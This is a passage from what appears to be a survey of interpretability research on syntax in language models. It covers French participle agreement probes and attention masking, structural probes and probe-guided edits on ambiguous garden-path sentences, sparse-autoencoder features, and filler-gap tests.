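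The same team had run into this problem when they introduced the participle test in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?* (2021), whose title refers to an early chatbot that matched patterns. They graded each sentence by how many heuristics give the right answer, using four heuristics at first and later adding a fifth, the noun before *que*. All five give the wrong answer on one of the hardest sentences in the 2023 study. The sentence opens with *ce soir* ("this evening"). Its subject is *les hommes que j'ai postés sur la route* ("the men I posted on the road"), followed by a second relative clause that describes the road and ends in *le roi* ("the king"). The verb *prendront* ("will take") comes next and is plural to agree with *hommes*. But the first noun is *soir*, the nearest noun is *roi*, the noun before the nearest *que* is *route*, and most of the words marked for number are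 singular.

| Heuristics that succeed | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participle sentences | 32,149 | 12,711 | 9,159 | 10,621 | 2,870 | 987 |
| Transformer (%) | 99.3 | 96.3 | 91.7 | 87.4 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| LSTM (%) | 95.3 | 85.9 | 71.9 | 62.2 | 37.4 | 40.2 |
| Verb sentences | 14,708 | 3,799 | 4,189 | 3,166 | 1,451 | 269 |
| Transformer (%) | 99.6 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 97.7 | 96.8 | 94.1 |
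| LSTM (%) | 98.6 | 95.2 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 74.7 |

A model that followed any one of the five rules would get every sentence in the last column wrong. The transformer's scores on these sentences, 94.1 per cent for verbs and 73.8 per cent for participles, are therefore much better evidence of grammatical knowledge than its overall scores, although these sentences make up only about 1 per cent of the total. (An appendix to the study gives 76.1 instead of 73.8.) The LSTM fell below 50 per cent on the hardest participles, so heuristics probably explain much of its success on the easier ones.

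The right answer to the hardest items is nearly always plural (in 99 per cent of the participle sentences and 96 per cent of the verb sentences), so a sixth heuristic, "choose the plural if anything earlier is plural", would get almost all of them right. The transformer's results on singular sentences make it unlikely that it relies on this heuristic. At least one of the five heuristics fails on roughly 14,000 of the 44,599 singular participle sentences, usually because something earlier is plural. The sixth heuristic would fail on most of these 14,000, whereas the transformer made only about 360 errors on all the singular sentences together.

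The transformer instead favours the singular. It was right on 99.2 per cent of singular participles but only 86.2 per cent of plural ones, so about nine in ten of its errors were singular forms where the plural was correct. This bias is the main reason it scored below the best heuristic.

The training text may explain the bias. Only 0.35 per cent of its sentences contain this kind of participle, and about a tenth of those break the rule. In everyday French, people often leave the participle in its default form, the masculine singular. If all the violations were of this kind, and 35 per cent of the objects were plural, as in the test set, more than a quarter of the plural objects in the training text would have come with a singular participle. Some of the transformer's errors may therefore accurately reflect how people write.

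Familiar word combinations seem to matter less. When Li and colleagues ran Gulordava and colleagues' nonsense-word test, the transformer's accuracy fell from 98.9 to 95.5 per cent on verbs, and only from 94.6 to 93.9 on participles. The LSTM lost 7.3 points on verbs and 5.0 on participles. But these averages include all the easy sentences, so they could hide a failure like BERT's, which showed up on nonsense sentences mainly when an attractor came before the verb.

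### The same information in the same places

To find out where the transformer stores the number of the cue, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of its last layer. They used a separate probe for each part of speech and each part of the sentence.

| Part of the sentence | Participle | Main verb |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cue | 58.6 | 59.5 |
| From the cue to the target | 92.3 | 93.0 |
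| After the target | 73.6 | 78.1 |

The first row is a useful baseline. In a left-to-right model, words before the cue cannot carry information about it, except for determiners and adjectives that already show its number. A probe that relied on memorising words would do well there too.

The second row includes the cue itself, whose ending shows its number, so a high average is not surprising. A better test is whether other words between the cue and the target also carry the cue's number. In *How Distributed are Distributed Representations?*, Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2022) studied only participles. They probed 1,940 sentences with a fixed pattern, such as *magasin d'habits qu'ils ont vu* ("clothes shop that they have seen"), where *magasin* is singular but *habits*, *ils* and *ont* are plural. The probes still identified the first noun's number almost perfectly at every position up to the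 participle. After the participle, their accuracy dropped quickly, especially if the sentence contained an attractor. The 2023 study found the same for main verbs. The transformer therefore seems to carry the cue's number forward until it has produced the target, and then to keep much less of this information.

The 2022 study also compared sentences in which the transformer chose the right participle with those in which it chose the wrong one. Between the cue and the participle, the probes scored 94.6 per cent on the first group and 83.9 per cent on the second. Most of this difference may come from the mix of sentences rather than from the model storing number poorly. Most of the errors involve plurals, and the probes also did worse on the second group before the cue (51.6 per cent against 60.2), where nothing in the sentence had yet shown the number.

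To see how many of a state's 768 values a probe needs, Li and colleagues trained it to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P(y_i \mid \mathbf{x}_i; \mathbf{w}) + \frac{1}{C}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is a hidden state, $y_i$ is the number of the cue, and $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights. The second term penalises large weights, so training sets a weight to zero unless it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty. A smaller $C$ leaves fewer non-zero weights. With only 90 of the hidden state's 768 values, the probe was 90.1 per cent accurate, compared with 94.8 per cent with all of them. A new probe trained on the other 678 values was 93.8 per cent accurate, so the 90 values were sufficient but not necessary.

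This resembles the invented network that kept two copies of the subject's number. Deleting the 90 values might have no effect on the participle even if the model normally uses them, because it could use the others instead. Li and colleagues intervened on the connections between words and did not try this deletion.

Based on the probes alone, the transformer seems to handle participles and verbs in the same way, which is unsurprising because both must agree in number with the same noun.

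### Hiding *que*

Self-attention forms a word's new vector as a weighted average:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_j a_j\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

The weights $a_j$ add up to 1. A left-to-right transformer already masks later words, setting their weights to zero so that it cannot use them. Li and colleagues extended this mask to chosen earlier words, but only when the model predicted the target. If the weights were 0.5 for *que*, 0.3 for the cue and 0.2 for everything else, masking *que* would change them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

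Their example is "Les cadeaux que le directeur a acceptés" ("The gifts that the director has accepted"). The table gives the log probability of each form of the participle.

| | *acceptés* (plural, correct) | *accepté* (singular) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | −5.9 | −8.3 | 2.4 |
| *Que* hidden | −13.7 | −11.9 | −1.8 |

If these are natural logarithms, the plural went from being 11 times as likely as the singular to about a sixth as likely. But the intervention also made both forms much less likely, lowering the singular's log probability by 3.6 and the plural's by 7.8. Without *que*, the model gave this verb very little probability in either form. The fall of 3.6 shared by both forms could be general disruption, and only the plural's further fall of 4.2 concerns agreement.

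Hiding *que* affected the two constructions very differently across the whole test sets. The table gives the transformer's accuracy in per cent. The "hardest" sentences are those on which all five heuristics fail. When the cue is hidden, its determiners and adjectives are hidden with it, since they also show its number.

| Hidden from the target | Participle, all | Participle, hardest | Verb, all | Verb, hardest |
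|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.6 | 73.8 | 98.9 | 94.1 |
| *Que* | 78.8 | 30.8 | 96.7 | 89.3 |
| The cue | 71.4 | 33.1 | 89.1 | 67.9 |
| The cue and *que* | 66.9 | 10.0 | 86.0 | 63.8 |
| All other words in between | 87.1 | 63.0 | 82.0 | 51.0 |

On the hardest sentences, hiding *que* lowered accuracy by 43 points for participles and 5 for verbs. The drop for verbs was never more than 6.2 points at any level of difficulty. The grammar predicts this difference between participles and verbs, but the probes had not shown it.

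The amount of material hidden cannot explain the result for participles, because hiding all the other words between the cue and the participle lowered accuracy much less than hiding *que* alone. The 2022 study found the same pattern when it sorted sentences by the number of attractors. With two attractors, accuracy was 71.4 per cent with nothing hidden, 36.4 per cent with *que* hidden, and 68.3 per cent with all the other words except the auxiliary hidden.

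Distance does not seem to explain the contrast. *Que* is usually closer to the participle than to the main verb, but the subject is even further from the verb than *que* is, and hiding the subject had a much larger effect.

### Why accuracy falls below chance

The accuracy of 30.8 per cent is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two forms, probably because of a default to the singular. Always choosing the singular would score only about 1 per cent on the hardest participles, since 99 per cent of them are plural.

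A second possible explanation is that the model fell back on one of the heuristics. All of them fail on the hardest sentences, so this would also put accuracy below chance there. On the easiest sentences, however, every heuristic is right, so a model that fell back on one would lose no accuracy. Hiding both the cue and *que* lowered accuracy on these sentences from 99.3 to 92.5 per cent, close to the 94 per cent that always choosing the singular would give. Over the whole participle set, accuracy with both hidden was 66.9 per cent, and 65 per cent of the participles are singular. Both results fit a default to the singular much better than a return to heuristics.

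Li and colleagues confirm that hiding words lowered accuracy more on plurals than on singulars in both constructions, but they point out that the difference between the constructions remains. The makeup of the test sets supports this point. The hardest verb sentences are almost all plural too, so a general preference for the singular would also have lowered accuracy on them once *que* was hidden.

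But the singular is also the correct form for a participle with no object before it, as in "il a vu les bureaux", whereas a main verb always has to agree with its subject. Hiding *que* may therefore remove the sign that an object came first, rather than information about that object's number. The model would then be applying the right rule to what remains of the sentence. This would still be a grammatical use of *que*, but a different one. The *cadeaux* example only partly fits this explanation, since *accepté* should not have become so much less likely if the model had taken the clause for an ordinary one.

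Masking cannot distinguish these possibilities because it removes everything a word contributes, not only its number. A researcher could test them with activation patching, by copying the state of *que* from a sentence with a plural cue into one with a singular cue. If the participle became plural, *que* must have supplied the number, because a default to the singular could not produce that result.

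The masking results also do not rule out the best heuristic. A model that matches the participle to the noun before *que* has to find *que* first, so hiding *que* would do just as much harm. The transformer's behaviour on the hardest sentences does rule out that heuristic, which always fails on them, while the transformer is right about three times out of four. But the behavioural score does not identify the words the model uses, so masking is still needed to find them.

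### The other words in the relative clause

The verb results are harder to reconcile with the grammar. On the hardest sentences, accuracy fell to 67.9 per cent when the subject was hidden and to 51.0 per cent when the other words between subject and verb were hidden, although the verb agrees with none of them. Li and colleagues conclude that transformers rely mainly on the grammatically relevant words, which is right for participles, but for verbs the words in between contributed more than the subject.

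They suggest that the model uses these words to find where the relative clause begins and ends, in line with the AlterRep finding that BERT uses clause boundaries to choose a verb's number. Another possibility is that the words in between pass the subject's number on to the verb. Masking blocks only the direct route from the subject to the verb. Every word after the subject has already had access to it, and probes recovered the subject's number from those words with high accuracy. In BERT, Lasri and colleagues found that most of the number information reached the verb indirectly. A similar indirect route here would explain why hiding the subject did only moderate harm and hiding the words in between did more.

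Hiding the words in between also removes far more of the sentence for verbs, where the cue and target are 11 words apart on average, than for participles, so some of the damage may come from losing context in general. Blocking every word's access to the subject, as Lasri and colleagues did, would show how much information reaches the target indirectly. Erasing only number information from the words in between would test the explanation based on clause boundaries.

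The indirect route also complicates the comparison of *que* in the two constructions. By the time the model reaches the main verb, the words of the relative clause have had access to *que* and may already carry information from it. The small effect of hiding *que* therefore shows that the verb does not need direct access to it, but *que* could still be relevant to the verb, especially if Li and colleagues are right that clause boundaries matter. The participle result is more secure, because there the direct connection clearly makes a difference.

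### Participle agreement in larger models

These results come from small transformers trained on one encyclopedia. Newer and larger models have been tested behaviourally. For *QFrBLiMP*, Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) collected 1,761 minimal pairs from an official Quebec guide to French usage and tested 77 open models on them. Ninety-seven of the pairs concern past participles.

| | Pairs correct, out of 97 | Per cent |
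|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 92 | 94.85 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 91 | 93.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 89 | 91.75 |
| Bloom, 560 million | 87 | 89.69 |
| Majority vote of 12 Quebec students | 88 | 90.72 |

The models differ by at most five pairs, so the table gives little evidence about which is best or whether size matters. People learn this rule at school, and the students' score shows that they do not always follow it.

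We cannot compare these percentages directly with the 94.6 per cent for Li and colleagues' transformer. The 97 pairs cover participle agreement of every kind, including sentences without a relative clause, such as "elles se sont senties très fatiguées" ("they felt very tired"). The pairs are also not graded by how well simple heuristics work on them, so a high score could come from sentences on which a simple rule is enough. The guide is freely available online, so the models may have seen its sentences in training.

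Researchers usually cannot run probability-based tests on closed models because they have no access to the probabilities. *COLE* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) instead asked models, including closed ones up to GPT-5, to pick the grammatical sentence. Several of the 95 models scored 100 per cent on 77 French pairs. Those pairs test agreement and other grammar in general, so a perfect score does not show how the same models would do on the few participle sentences where the noun before *que* is the wrong one to match.

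## Temporarily ambiguous sentences

Most readers of "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" first take *the deer* to be the object of *hunted*. This leaves *ran* without a subject, so when they reach it they have to reinterpret *the deer* as its subject. Psycholinguists call this a garden-path sentence because its opening leads readers towards the wrong structure. A comma after *hunted* would prevent the mistake.

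Up to *deer*, the sentence has two possible structures, with *deer* as either the object of *hunted* or the subject of the next verb. This ambiguity makes such sentences useful for comparing the three kinds of evidence. The probability of the next word shows which structure a model favours, since a comma fits the object reading and *ran* fits the subject reading. A probe can test whether the hidden states link *deer* to *hunted*, and an edit that breaks this link should make *ran* more likely. Such an edit can move the model between two grammatical structures, whereas reversing the subject's number in the agreement experiments pushed it towards an ungrammatical verb.

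Researchers call this type NP/Z because the first verb can take either a noun phrase or nothing ("zero") as its object. In the NP/S type, the verb can take either a noun phrase or a whole clause ("sentence"). Baitalik and Datta (2026), in *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, give the example "The girl knew the answer was wrong all along", where *the answer* first looks like the object of *knew*. They measured surprisal at the word that settles the structure, here *was*, and compared it with surprisal in a matched control sentence. In NP/Z sentences, surprisal was higher than in the control by 5.9 for GPT-2 and 3.3 for BERT-base. BERT also uses the words that follow, so the two figures are not directly comparable. GPT-2's increase was much smaller in NP/S sentences.

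Surprisal predicts where people slow down better than it predicts how much. In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026), the predicted slowdowns were orders of magnitude too small even when the researchers restricted a model with a built-in parser to the wrong structure.

### Reading a tree from distances

A probe for number only has to choose between two labels, but a probe for a parse has to recover links among all the words in a sentence. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced a way to read all the links at once. The method uses dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In the correct reading of the deer sentence, *deer* links to *ran* as its subject, and *hunted* links to *ran* as the verb of the *while*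 clause, so *deer* and *hunted* are two links apart. In the object reading, *deer* links directly to *hunted*, so they are one link apart.

The structural probe is a matrix $B$ that turns hidden states into points whose squared distances approximate distances in the tree:

$$d_B(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j)^2 = \big(B(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)\big)^{T}\big(B(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)\big) \approx d_{\text{tree}}(i,j)$$

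Training fits a single $B$ for all sentences by minimising the average gap between the two sides over every pair of words. Suppose the hidden states have only three numbers, and $B$ keeps the first two and drops the third:

| Word | Hidden state | After applying $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| hunted | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| deer | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| ran | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 0) |

The squared distance is 1 between *deer* and *ran*, 1 between *hunted* and *ran*, and 1² + 1² = 2 between *deer* and *hunted*, as in the correct tree. If we change the state of *deer* to (1, 1, −1), its squared distance is 1 from *hunted* and 2 from *ran*, which gives the object reading. The third number has no effect on these distances, so it can encode something other than syntax. Squaring helps because the squared lengths of perpendicular steps add up, as the numbers of links along a path do.

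Hewitt and Manning then built a tree for each sentence by linking all its words with the smallest total distance. On newspaper text, this recovered 82.5 per cent of the correct links from the best layer of BERT-large and 77.0 per cent from ELMo. An untrained LSTM layer on top of ELMo's word vectors gave 59.8 per cent, so training on text added about 17 points to ELMo's score. Linking each word to the next gave 48.9 per cent. Accuracy stopped improving once $B$ produced 64 to 128 numbers per word, so the tree takes up only a small part of the hidden state. A companion probe uses the squared length of $B\mathbf{h}$ to predict a word's depth, which is its number of links from the root of the tree.

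### Editing BERT towards one parse

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used such probes in *What if This Modified That?* to edit BERT's hidden states and test whether its predictions depend on the syntax tree that the probes decode. For an ambiguous sentence, they chose one of its two parses and changed the states step by step to reduce the probe's error on that parse. Giulianelli and colleagues had nudged an LSTM's states in a similar way, but Tucker and colleagues continued until 5,000 consecutive steps brought no improvement. They then ran the edited states through BERT's remaining layers.

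They tested two versions of BERT, one trained to fill in masked words and one trained further to answer questions by selecting part of a text.

| Version | Sentence | What the structure decides |
|---|---|---|
| Masked words | The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling | *Were* if *the boy and the dog* belong together, *was* if *the dog* starts a new clause |
| Masked words | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran | A pronoun such as *she* if *the vet* is the object, an adverb such as *immediately* if it is the subject of *ran* |
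| Question answering | The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge | Whether the desperate people include the women |
| Question answering | The girl saw the boy with the telescope | Who had the telescope |

In the masked-word model, edits guided by distance probes shifted the predictions as expected. With a three-layer probe, editing layers 6 to 14, among others, towards the plural parse raised the probability of plural verbs. In the sentences about the vet, editing layers 4 to 13 towards the adverb parse raised the probability of adverbs. Three-layer probes produced larger effects than linear ones, which counts against always preferring the simplest probe. Edits guided by depth probes had no consistent effect, even though those probes also predicted the trees well.

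The edits covered the whole sentence, including the masked word's state, which allows another explanation. An adverb and a pronoun occupy different places in the tree, so an edit towards one parse may change which part of speech the later layers produce without making BERT regroup the other words. Repeating the experiment with the masked word's state left unedited would separate the two explanations.

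In the question-answering model, the effects were small and inconsistent, and depended more on the layer than on the parse. Probes still recovered the trees accurately from its states, and the edits changed those trees as intended. Tucker and colleagues suggested that this model might not use the syntactic information the probes detect, but said they could not prove it.

### Redundant copies and dropout probes

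If a model stores the same information twice, as the invented network does with the subject's number, an edit guided by a probe may change only the copy that the model does not use. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this had happened.

First they looked for redundancy in versions of BERT-base. They split each 768-number hidden state from layer 4 into halves and estimated how much information each half and the whole state contained about a word's depth in the tree. The table gives the results in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

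| Model | First half | Second half | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Natural language inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Much of the information about depth is available from either half of the masked-word model's state. The whole state contained 2.7 nats, hardly more than the second half alone. If the halves held entirely different information about depth, the whole would contain at least their sum, 4.8 nats.

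Their solution was the dropout probe. During training, it sets a random selection of its input values to zero, chosen anew for each batch. Suppose a state has two copies of some information and each has a 50 per cent chance of being zeroed. A probe that relies on one copy loses the information half the time, but a probe that uses both loses it only a quarter of the time. Training therefore favours spreading the probe's weights over every copy. The researchers switch the zeroing off when they edit the state, and the edit then changes all the copies the probe has learned to use.

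With the masked-word model, ordinary depth probes again had little or no effect, but those trained with 40 per cent of their input zeroed had a clear effect. BERT therefore seems to use information about depth, contrary to what the earlier experiment suggested.

Interventions also changed the question-answering model's answers about who was tall in sentences such as "I saw the men and the women were tall". The answers shifted by at most 2 per cent between the two parses with ordinary distance probes at layer 2, and by about 20 per cent with 50 per cent dropout. Effects on the relative clause and telescope sentences were smaller, but dropout increased them too.

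Redundancy may not fully explain the change from the 2021 result. The new question-answering model was a smaller version of BERT with different training, and Tucker and colleagues trained their probes for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 30. Longer training alone increased the effect of ordinary distance probes. But the comparison with and without dropout used the same model and training limit, so dropout clearly made a difference. Some of that difference could come from larger edits, since the researchers matched edits by the probe's remaining error and not by how far each edit moved the states.

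Dropout made the probes worse at predicting syntax trees but better at guiding edits, so choosing a probe by its accuracy would have meant using one whose edits did not reveal the effect.

Tucker and colleagues also improved the question-answering model's answers by editing its layer 4 states towards the correct parse. One test sentence was "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green", where the singular *was* shows that the cabinet is green. The edits usually helped more when the probes had more dropout. As in the LSTM repair, the researchers supplied the correct syntactic information, so the model may not find the structure unaided.

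Two models trained for natural language inference always judged that a sentence about keys in green cabinets implied "The keys are green", and no edit changed their probabilities by more than 1 per cent. In a second test, edits towards the correct parse did not improve either model, but one was already 99 per cent accurate and had little room to improve.

### Partial parses in GPT-2

Unlike BERT, a left-to-right model has to process an ambiguity before the rest of the sentence arrives, and cannot later revise the states it has already computed. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 handles such ambiguities, using NP/Z sentences such as "Even though the band left the party went on".

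They began with the structural probe. Before GPT-2 read *went*, the probe's distances linked *party* to *left* as the verb's object. The state for *went* was then closer to *party* than the state for *left* was, which changed the tree without changing any earlier state. But this probe always produces a complete tree, and it gives no probabilities for alternative parses.

Eisape and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the actions of a step-by-step parser. This parser keeps a stack of words whose links are incomplete. At each step it either links the top two words, in either direction, or adds the next word of the sentence to the stack. After "Even though the band left the party", the top two words are *left* and *party*. Linking them makes *party* the object of *left*, while adding the next word leaves *party* free to become a subject.

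They compared three ways of predicting the next action. The first used the structural probe's distance between the top two words, $s_1$ and $s_2$:

$$P(\text{next word}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{d_B(\mathbf{h}_{s_1},\mathbf{h}_{s_2})-\tau}{\beta}\right)$$

The probe learns a threshold $\tau$, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the probability changes around it. Words that are far apart are unlikely to be linked, so the parser probably moves on to the next word. The second probe fed the hidden states of the same two words into a small neural network. The third used all the earlier words and parser actions instead of the stack. The third was best at predicting individual actions, but the second produced more accurate parses.

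To test whether the probes predicted GPT-2's behaviour, Eisape and colleagues replaced *left* with *performed*, a verb that is unlikely to take *the party* as its object. This made "went on" less surprising to GPT-2, and the second probe's preference between the two parses changed in the same direction. The probe therefore predicted the average effect of changing the verb, a weaker result than predicting GPT-2's preference for each sentence. Contrary to one prediction, the continuation that required the object reading was no less surprising after *left* than after *performed*.

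They then edited GPT-2's states to raise the probability of one parser action. Only the second probe produced the expected changes. Its strongest effect was in layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, where an edit towards the subject reading made continuations such as "went on" about eight times as likely on average. (Eisape and colleagues equate this with 3 nats, but a factor of eight is 3 bits, and 3 nats is a factor of 20.) They describe the effects as small in absolute terms. The edits also had less predictable effects on control continuations that fitted both readings or neither, so they probably changed more than the intended link.

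The edits support the claim that GPT-2 uses information about whether *party* attaches to *left*, which is narrower than Eisape and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-2 learns stack-like representations. The stack itself is part of the parsing program, which keeps track of it and selects the two words that the probe examines. The program also takes the next word when a modifier of the object is about to follow, as in "the party that was raging", so taking the next word does not always indicate the subject reading.

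### Sparse features behind each reading

Every probe so far started from a property that the researchers had chosen. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, instead searched for whatever affected a model's choice and interpreted it afterwards. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands:

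$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activity at one point in the model, and $\mathbf{f}$ lists how active each feature is. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second equation reconstructs the original activity as $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises active features, so most features are zero for any one word. Individual units often respond to several unrelated things, but researchers hope that each sparse feature responds to only one.

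Most of the experiments used Pythia-70m, a transformer with 70 million weights, whose autoencoders have 32,768 features each. Given "After the politician signed the bill", the model assigned a higher probability to a comma than to *was*, which fits the object reading. Given the NP/S fragment "The guitarist knew the song", it assigned a higher probability to *was* than to a full stop, which fits the clause reading.

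With $m$ as the difference between the two probabilities, Hanna and Mueller estimated each feature's contribution to the preference as

$$\text{contribution} \approx a\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where $a$ is the feature's activity. A feature with activity 0.4 and a slope of 0.5 contributes about 0.2. They averaged the slope over several values between zero and $a$, because it can change along the way, and kept features whose estimated contribution exceeded 0.1 in either direction. This left 65 features for NP/Z and 155 for NP/S, which they labelled by hand after looking at the text that activated each one most.

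Most features in the lower layers were word detectors. One responded only to *the*, which occurs in both readings and should not favour either. Features in the upper layers were more syntactic. One marked places where a subordinate clause could end, another marked subjects of embedded clauses, and a third responded mainly to objects and to nouns after prepositions. Their effects generally went in the direction their labels implied.

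Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model uses both syntactic features and irrelevant heuristics. But the word detectors are weak evidence for heuristics, because any model must represent the words in its input. A detector for *the* could affect the output by helping a syntactic feature recognise a noun phrase. Hanna and Mueller did not test the connections between features, a test needed to tell whether a detector contributes to syntactic processing or to a heuristic.

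They tested the syntactic features directly. In NP/Z sentences, they switched on the subject features and switched off the object features at the final noun, and moved the end-of-clause signal from the noun back to the verb. Pythia then preferred *was* to the comma. In NP/S sentences, they switched the subject features off and the object features on, and switched off features for verbs that introduce a clause. Pythia then preferred a full stop. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The results held on nearly 8,000 further sentences of each type, although the features came from only 24.

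The selected features are only part of the mechanism. Hanna and Mueller removed all the other features except those in the lowest layers, then measured how much of the model's preference remained. A score of 1 would mean that the selected features reproduced the preference exactly. The scores were 0.20 for NP/S and 3.48 for NP/Z. The high NP/Z score suggests that the selection missed many features that work against the preference. For the larger Gemma-2-2b, the scores were 0.07 and 0.23, and getting close to 1 would take more than a thousand features.

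Gemma's responses to the edits were also less clear. The NP/Z edit reversed its preference, but in NP/S sentences the probability of the full stop rose only to 0.004 while that of *was* fell to almost nothing, so some other word had probably become the most likely continuation. Edits to sparse features can also fail. *Priors in Time* (2025) used a task about tracking a position on a graph and found that editing the features of standard sparse autoencoders hardly ever changed the position implied by the model's predictions.

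Hanna and Mueller also asked whether Pythia represents both readings at once. Features for each reading were active on the same ambiguous sentences, and a probe based on Eisape and colleagues' design gave both parses a moderate probability. The probe result is less convincing, because the probe also gave some probability to both parses in most sentences that allowed only one. The overlap between the two methods is better evidence that they detect the same thing. In layers 3 and 4, 35 to 45 per cent of the features that affected the model's choice were also among those that most affected the probe, compared with almost none expected by chance.

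### Comprehension questions

People often keep part of their first reading after finishing a garden-path sentence. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", many say that the boy fed the chicken. Hanna and Mueller tested whether the features that guide a model's next-word predictions also help it answer comprehension questions about such sentences. Pythia usually gave the same answer to every question, so they used Gemma, which answered 83.3 per cent of questions correctly for NP/S sentences and 70.9 per cent for NP/Z sentences.

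The two tasks used almost entirely different features. Of the features selected for either task, 0 per cent were selected for both for NP/S and 0.2 per cent for NP/Z. The features that mattered most for the questions had little to do with either parse, and many promoted *yes* or *no*. One kind responded to phrases such as "Of course". Removing the ten features that most favoured the correct NP/Z reading left accuracy on NP/Z questions at 70.9 per cent.

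The overlap figures are based on incomplete sets of features, which may leave out some shared features. The removal test has a similar limit, since Gemma could have relied on other features that encode the same structure. Also, showing that a model uses a syntactic feature to predict the next word does not establish that it uses the feature to interpret the sentence.

### What remains of the abandoned reading

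In a left-to-right model, the state at *the deer* does not change when *ran* appears. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether this unchanged state affects the text that follows. The models read a garden-path sentence and then a fragment such as "While the nurse washed the baby". Ding measured how strongly they favoured treating *the baby* as the object of *washed* by comparing the probability of a comma after *the baby* with the probability of a comma before it. Control sentences adjusted for the missing comma and the choice of verb.

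All 22 models in the main experiment favoured the object reading more after a garden-path sentence than the controls predicted. The average increase was 0.72 nats, which about doubles the odds. This increase was 76 per cent as large as the effect of a sentence in which *the deer* was the object.

Ding used activation patching to find where the effect came from in nine models with 1.4 to 70 billion weights. Replacing the states of *the deer* with states from a version with a comma, where the phrase is already a subject, left 37 per cent of the effect on average and only about 1 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, though with wide margins of error. Replacing the states of *ran into the woods* left the average effect intact. As a control, Ding replaced the states of *the deer* with states from another context in which the phrase still looked like an object, and most of the effect remained.

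A linear probe could tell object phrases from subject phrases with 96 to 99 per cent accuracy in all seven models, even though it was trained on sentences without commas and tested on sentences with them. But when Ding moved the states along the direction that separates the two roles, this reduced the effect more than random directions did in only three models. The models seem to use a richer encoding of the object role than this one direction captures. The probe and this edit alone would have suggested that the models made little use of the information, and only replacing the whole state showed how much they relied on it.

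The models also tended to answer *yes* when asked whether the man hunted the deer. Among the ten models that could answer the unambiguous control questions, the sentences that produced more of these *yes* answers did not have a stronger effect on later text (correlations from −0.30 to 0.15). This agrees with Hanna and Mueller's finding that models use largely different features to answer questions and to predict words.

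## Questions, relative clauses and the gaps they leave

The French relative clause *qu'il a vus* contains a filler-gap dependency, the link between *que* and the empty object position after the verb. English questions have these dependencies too. In "I know what the lion devoured __ at sunrise", *what* is the filler and the blank marks the gap. Several rarer constructions also have gaps. To handle these sentences, a model must predict that a word will be missing, which agreement never requires.

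A filler can be many words away from its gap, but some phrases, called islands, block the connection. "I know who the family bought the painting that depicted __ last year" is ungrammatical because the gap is inside a relative clause, which is an island. John Robert Ross described islands in 1967. Children hear grammatical sentences but get little evidence about which sentences are ungrammatical, so many linguists have argued that people must be born with part of their knowledge of islands.

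### Measuring the expectation of a gap

*What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (Wilcox, Levy and colleagues, 2018) uses four versions of each test sentence, with and without a filler and with and without a gap. The numbers below are invented surprisals in bits, summed from the object position to the end of the clause.

| | No gap: "devoured a gazelle at sunrise" | Gap: "devoured at sunrise" |
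|---|---|---|
| I know *that* the lion … | 20 (grammatical) | 26 (ungrammatical) |
| I know *what* the lion … | 24 (ungrammatical) | 21 (grammatical) |

The two columns contain different words, so only the comparisons within a column are fair. *What* should make the sentence more surprising if there is no gap, and less surprising if there is one. The licensing interaction combines the two effects:

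$$I = \big[S(\textit{what},\text{no gap}) - S(\textit{that},\text{no gap})\big] - \big[S(\textit{what},\text{gap}) - S(\textit{that},\text{gap})\big]$$

The interaction here is (24 − 20) − (21 − 26) = 9 bits. If *what* only made everything after it 2 bits more surprising, both brackets would equal 2 and the interaction would be zero. The verb must also need an object. A gap after *ate* would be a poor test because "I know that the lion ate at sunrise" is grammatical without one.

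Wilcox and colleagues tested the large Google LSTM and the smaller English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained. Both had clearly positive interactions for gaps in subject position, in object position and after a preposition. Adding up to 12 words between the filler and the gap did not consistently weaken the interaction. A model that counted sequences of up to five words had an interaction of exactly zero.

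The test for islands was whether the interaction was smaller than in a similar sentence without an island. Both LSTMs passed for clauses beginning with *after* or *while*, and for most relative clauses. Neither learned that a phrase such as "the painting by __" is an island when it is the subject of its clause but not when it is the object. The Google model allowed gaps in both positions, and the smaller model allowed them in neither.

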